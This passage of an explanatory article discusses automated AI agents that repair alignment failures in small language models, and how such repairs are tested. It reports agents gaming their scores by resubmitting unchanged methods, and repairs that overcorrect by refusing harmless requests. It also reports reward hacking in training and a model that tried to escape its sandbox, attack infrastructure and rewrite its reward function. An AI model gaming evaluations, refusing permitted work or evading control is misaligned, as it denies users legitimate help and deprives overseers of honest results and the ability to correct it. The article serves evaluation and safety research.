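| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | Qwen3.5-2B | 79% | An agent using tools |
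| Jailbreaks | Phi-4-mini | 67% | Another family of jailbreaks |
| Social bias | Olmo-3-7B | 60% | Stories about two people, with other occupations |
| Privacy violation | Phi-4-mini | 57% | Another privacy regulation |
| Power seeking | Llama-3.2-3B | 41% | Unseen games from a benchmark already in use |
| Hallucination | Llama-3.2-3B | 40% | Checking summaries against their sources |
| Concealing uncertainty | Olmo-3-7B | 39% | Science questions |
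| Sycophancy | Qwen3.5-2B | 26% | False premises and repeated pressure from the user |

For each of the ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the unrepaired model on the held-out benchmark. Some of these tests were harder because they differed more from the benchmarks that the agents had optimised. The held-out test for prompt injection used a tool-using agent, which is a big change, whereas the held-out games were of the same kind as the original ones.

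Chen and colleagues then used the held-out results to choose which of the leading methods to examine further, so those results were no longer an independent test of the chosen methods. For a fresh test, they used Petri, an open-source auditing tool, to have Claude Sonnet 4.6 invent scenarios, talk to the repaired model and judge its behaviour. The chosen repairs reduced the failure in almost every comparison and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

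The check for lost capability was much weaker. It compared each repaired model with the original on 300 general-knowledge questions, 200 mathematics problems and 200 prompts with precise instructions to follow. A method failed only if the 95% confidence interval for the repaired model lay entirely below the one for the original. With so few questions, each interval extends about six points either way, so a score had to fall by roughly 11 to 13 points for the method to fail.

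All ten reported repairs passed the capability check, but scores for following instructions fell in every case, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. If the repairs had done no harm, the chance of all ten scores falling would be about one in a thousand, or a little higher because some repairs started from the same model. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their check rules out a collapse in capability but doesn't show that capability is unchanged. In a version of the paper with a more cautious title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, they write that the methods "largely" preserve capability, which fits these figures better.

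### Why one benchmark is not enough

Chen and colleagues tested whether using several benchmarks made a difference by giving one team of agents a single prompt-injection benchmark to optimise. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. Of two others that normally counted towards the score, it widened the gap by 11.9% on one and closed only 2.0% on the other, so the agents had learned to beat one benchmark without removing the model's weakness.

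A chart of the same experiment shows that this narrow method closed 69.4% of the gap on the held-out benchmark with the tool-using agent, almost as much as on the benchmark it was built for. A developer with only that held-out test would have concluded that the repair generalised well. A held-out test can reveal a narrow repair only if it differs from the training target in a way the repair doesn't handle. Designers often don't know in advance which differences those are, so several different held-out tests are safer than one.

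Three larger teams, each with eight agents, worked on jailbreaks, and each made progress on its own benchmark. When Chen and colleagues tested each winner on three other measures, including willingness to answer harmless requests, the average change was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1.

These teams also show that overcorrection can inflate a safety score enough to make a bad repair look better than a good one. A separate check rejected methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests. The rejected methods had typically closed 80.1% of the gap on one benchmark and 95.2% on another, compared with 28.6% and 43.1% for the accepted methods. After the most extreme method, the model answered only 6% of harmless requests.

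The same thing happened on a larger scale. Chen and colleagues set twelve agents to work for a week on GLM-4-32B, a model several times larger than those in the table, and scored it on ten kinds of harm at once with the Petri audit. They expected the agents to find ways of raising the score without making the model safer, and added four checks in advance:

- The model must still produce coherent text, because an auditor finds nothing harmful in babble.
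- It must not show more signs of recognising that it is in a test.
- It must not get significantly worse on any of the ten kinds of harm.
- It must not refuse harmless requests more than the original model did.

Of the 73 repairs that failed a check, 69 failed the last one because they increased refusals. The best repair to pass every check scored 21.6 out of 100, on a scale that combines how many kinds of harm improved with how much they improved. The best rejected repair scored 48.0 and did better on nine of the ten kinds of harm. On harassment and hate, for example, it closed 88.3% of the gap, compared with 32.5% for the repair that passed.

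Reducing one kind of harm rarely made another much worse, so the main trade-off was between overall safety and helpfulness. Chen and colleagues note that a week of searching doesn't rule out a method that improves safety as much without extra refusals.

### Small models and lucky winners

The models in the table have about 2 to 7 billion parameters, far fewer than commercial chatbots are thought to have, and a method that suits them may not suit a frontier model. In an early experiment on a larger model, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 repair an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. After about 60 hours, its best attempt had closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The result is promising, but in this experiment and the one on GLM-4-32B, the agents were optimising the audit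 score, so the audit was no longer the independent test it had been for the small models.

The reported scores are also likely to be too high, because each is the best of about 150. If 150 repairs were all equally good and chance typically moved each score up or down by 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points above the true value on average. Real repairs differ in quality, so some of the top repair's lead is usually real, but part of it will be luck.

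Some agents noticed this. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. One agent called resubmitting a "lottery on a fixed-quality model". None of the cheating attempts became a reported result, although one lucky repeat reached the top three for the failure it targeted.

The usual remedy is to test the winner again on cases that weren't used to choose it. When Chen and colleagues audited methods from different places in the ranking, the winner did little or no better than a method in the middle. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is safer, the unrepaired model scored 7.5 for deception, the middling method 5.4 and the winner 5.7. For prompt injection, the scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. Because the audit covered only two failures and a handful of methods, Chen and colleagues leave open whether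 further gains on the benchmarks stop mattering. The method at the bottom of the deception ranking scored 8.1, worse than no repair, even though it had improved slightly on every benchmark.

The study also leaves open whether the repairs survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Nobody has tested this, and Anthropic mentions the gap in its summary of the work. The benchmarks are also proxies. *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a post about three automated research projects at Arcadia Impact, reports that the metrics agents optimise often miss the spirit of the task, and that people who read the agents' logs often misunderstand what happened.

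### From test rates to a decision

When a repair lowers failures but raises false positives, the two rates alone are not enough to determine whether it is worthwhile. Suppose a chatbot receives 100,000 requests, 1,000 (1%) of them harmful. A repair cuts the failure rate on harmful requests from 20% to 2% but raises the rate of wrongful refusals on harmless requests from 1% to 5%.

The repair reduces failures by 180, from 200 to 20, but increases wrongful refusals by 3,960, from 990 to 4,950. It therefore adds 22 wrongful refusals for each failure it avoids.

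A test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, like A3's, would make this repair look excellent, since failures fall by 18 percentage points and false positives rise by only 4. But harmless requests are 99 times as common in this example, so small changes in how the model treats them add up. The result depends heavily on the share of harmful requests:

| Share of requests that are harmful | Failures avoided | Extra wrongful refusals | Refusals per failure avoided |
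|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,800 | 3,600 | 2 |
| 1% | 180 | 3,960 | 22 |
| 0.1% | 18 | 3,996 | 222 |

Whether preventing one failure justifies 22 wrongful refusals depends on how much harm the failure does. If $H$ is the harm from one failure and $F$ the harm from one wrongful refusal, the repair is worthwhile when $180H > 3{,}960F$, that is, when a failure is more than 22 times as bad as a refusal. If the failure is mild flattery, perhaps five times as bad as a wrongful refusal, the repair does more harm than good. If the failure is helping somebody to poison a relative, it may be many thousands of times as bad, and the repair is easily justified. The harm from a refusal also varies, because somebody who wants a joke can rephrase the request, but somebody who has taken too many tablets may not have time to.

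A repair can pass this test and still be too strong. Suppose a milder version cuts failures to 5% and raises wrongful refusals to only 2%. It avoids 150 failures and adds 990 refusals, or 6.6 refusals per failure avoided. The stronger version avoids 30 more failures but adds another 2,970 refusals, or 99 per failure. If a failure is 50 times as bad as a refusal, the stronger repair is better than none, but the milder one is better still. Developers who compare a repair only with the original model can miss this kind of overcorrection.

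The calculation also assumes that the false positive rate applies to all harmless requests. Developers usually measure it on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, which are much rarer in real use than requests for recipes or help with spreadsheets. If only 2,000 of the 99,000 harmless requests are of this kind, and the repair affects no others, the same rise from 1% to 5% adds 80 refusals, fewer than one for every two failures avoided. Developers need to estimate how common such requests are before deciding that a repair is too strong.

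### What zero failures can show

A repaired model may pass every case in a test, but this doesn't mean that its failure rate is zero. If the true rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

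The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The approximation works well once $n$ is above about 30.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

If a model passes all 20 harmful requests that A3 generates for one hypothesis, its failure rate on requests of that kind could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. This figure comes from the exact formula because 20 results are too few for the rule-of-three approximation. Developers would need about 60 passes without a failure to support a claim that the rate is below A3's target of 5%.

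The trials must also be independent, and test cases often aren't. Suppose a test has 1,000 requests, made up of 20 variations on each of 50 ideas, and the model treats all the variations on an idea alike. The test then amounts to only 50 trials, so a result with no failures is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 6%, not 0.3%.

The same problem affects whole collections of tests. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that pieces of safety evidence often share assumptions, methods and models, so treating them as independent can lead to a badly overconfident conclusion even when each piece is correct. Chen and colleagues' study has some of this overlap, because Claude models invented the repairs, monitored the agents for cheating, played the users in the audits and graded the answers. If those models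 share a blind spot, several tests that seem separate could miss the same fault. Having people read a sample of the conversations, or using another company's model as judge, would make the results less dependent on one another.

The formula gives a limit on failures only for the kinds of request that the developers sampled. People who want a model to misbehave will look for situations that the developers didn't think to include.

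### Limited release and a way back

Because tests can't rule out rare or unforeseen failures, developers can release a repaired model to a small share of users first and keep the old one ready. Suppose the 100,000 requests in the example arrive in one day and 1% of them go to the repaired model. With a false positive rate of 5%, the model wrongly refuses about 50 harmless requests a day, and the developers will soon hear about them. But it receives only about 10 harmful requests a day, so with a failure rate of 2%, it mishandles one every five days on average. Even if it never failed, the developers would need a month, or 300 harmful requests, to be confident that the failure rate was below 1%.

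In a limited release, an overcorrection tends to show up sooner than a repair that is too narrow. Complaints widen this gap because people object when a chatbot refuses to help them but may enjoy being flattered, as users did in OpenAI's test of GPT-4o. Developers therefore have to search the conversations for the original failure. It also helps if they decide before the release, when they have no launch to defend, which error rates would lead them to withdraw the model.

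Reverting to the old model is a good fallback only if its fault is tolerable for a while. In this example, reverting would raise the failure rate from 2% to 20%. If those failures are dangerous, a temporary instruction or a limit on what the model can do may be a better fallback.

During training, developers can also return to an earlier version of the model if they have saved one. According to ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* (2026), a report on Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic saw signs of reward hacking while training Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026 and discarded three days of training. This removed whatever the model had learned in those days but could not fix the training environments. In April the company stopped changing its environments for about a month to review them, and found reward hacking, broken tasks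 or wrong settings in more than 10% of them.

Anthropic also ran a deliberate version of the longer-optimisation test by training a model on 80 real environments that the company knew or believed to be exploitable. ITmedia reports that, in simulations, the model then tried to break out of its isolated test system, attack other people's infrastructure and rewrite its own reward function. The model had shown no comparable behaviour before this training.
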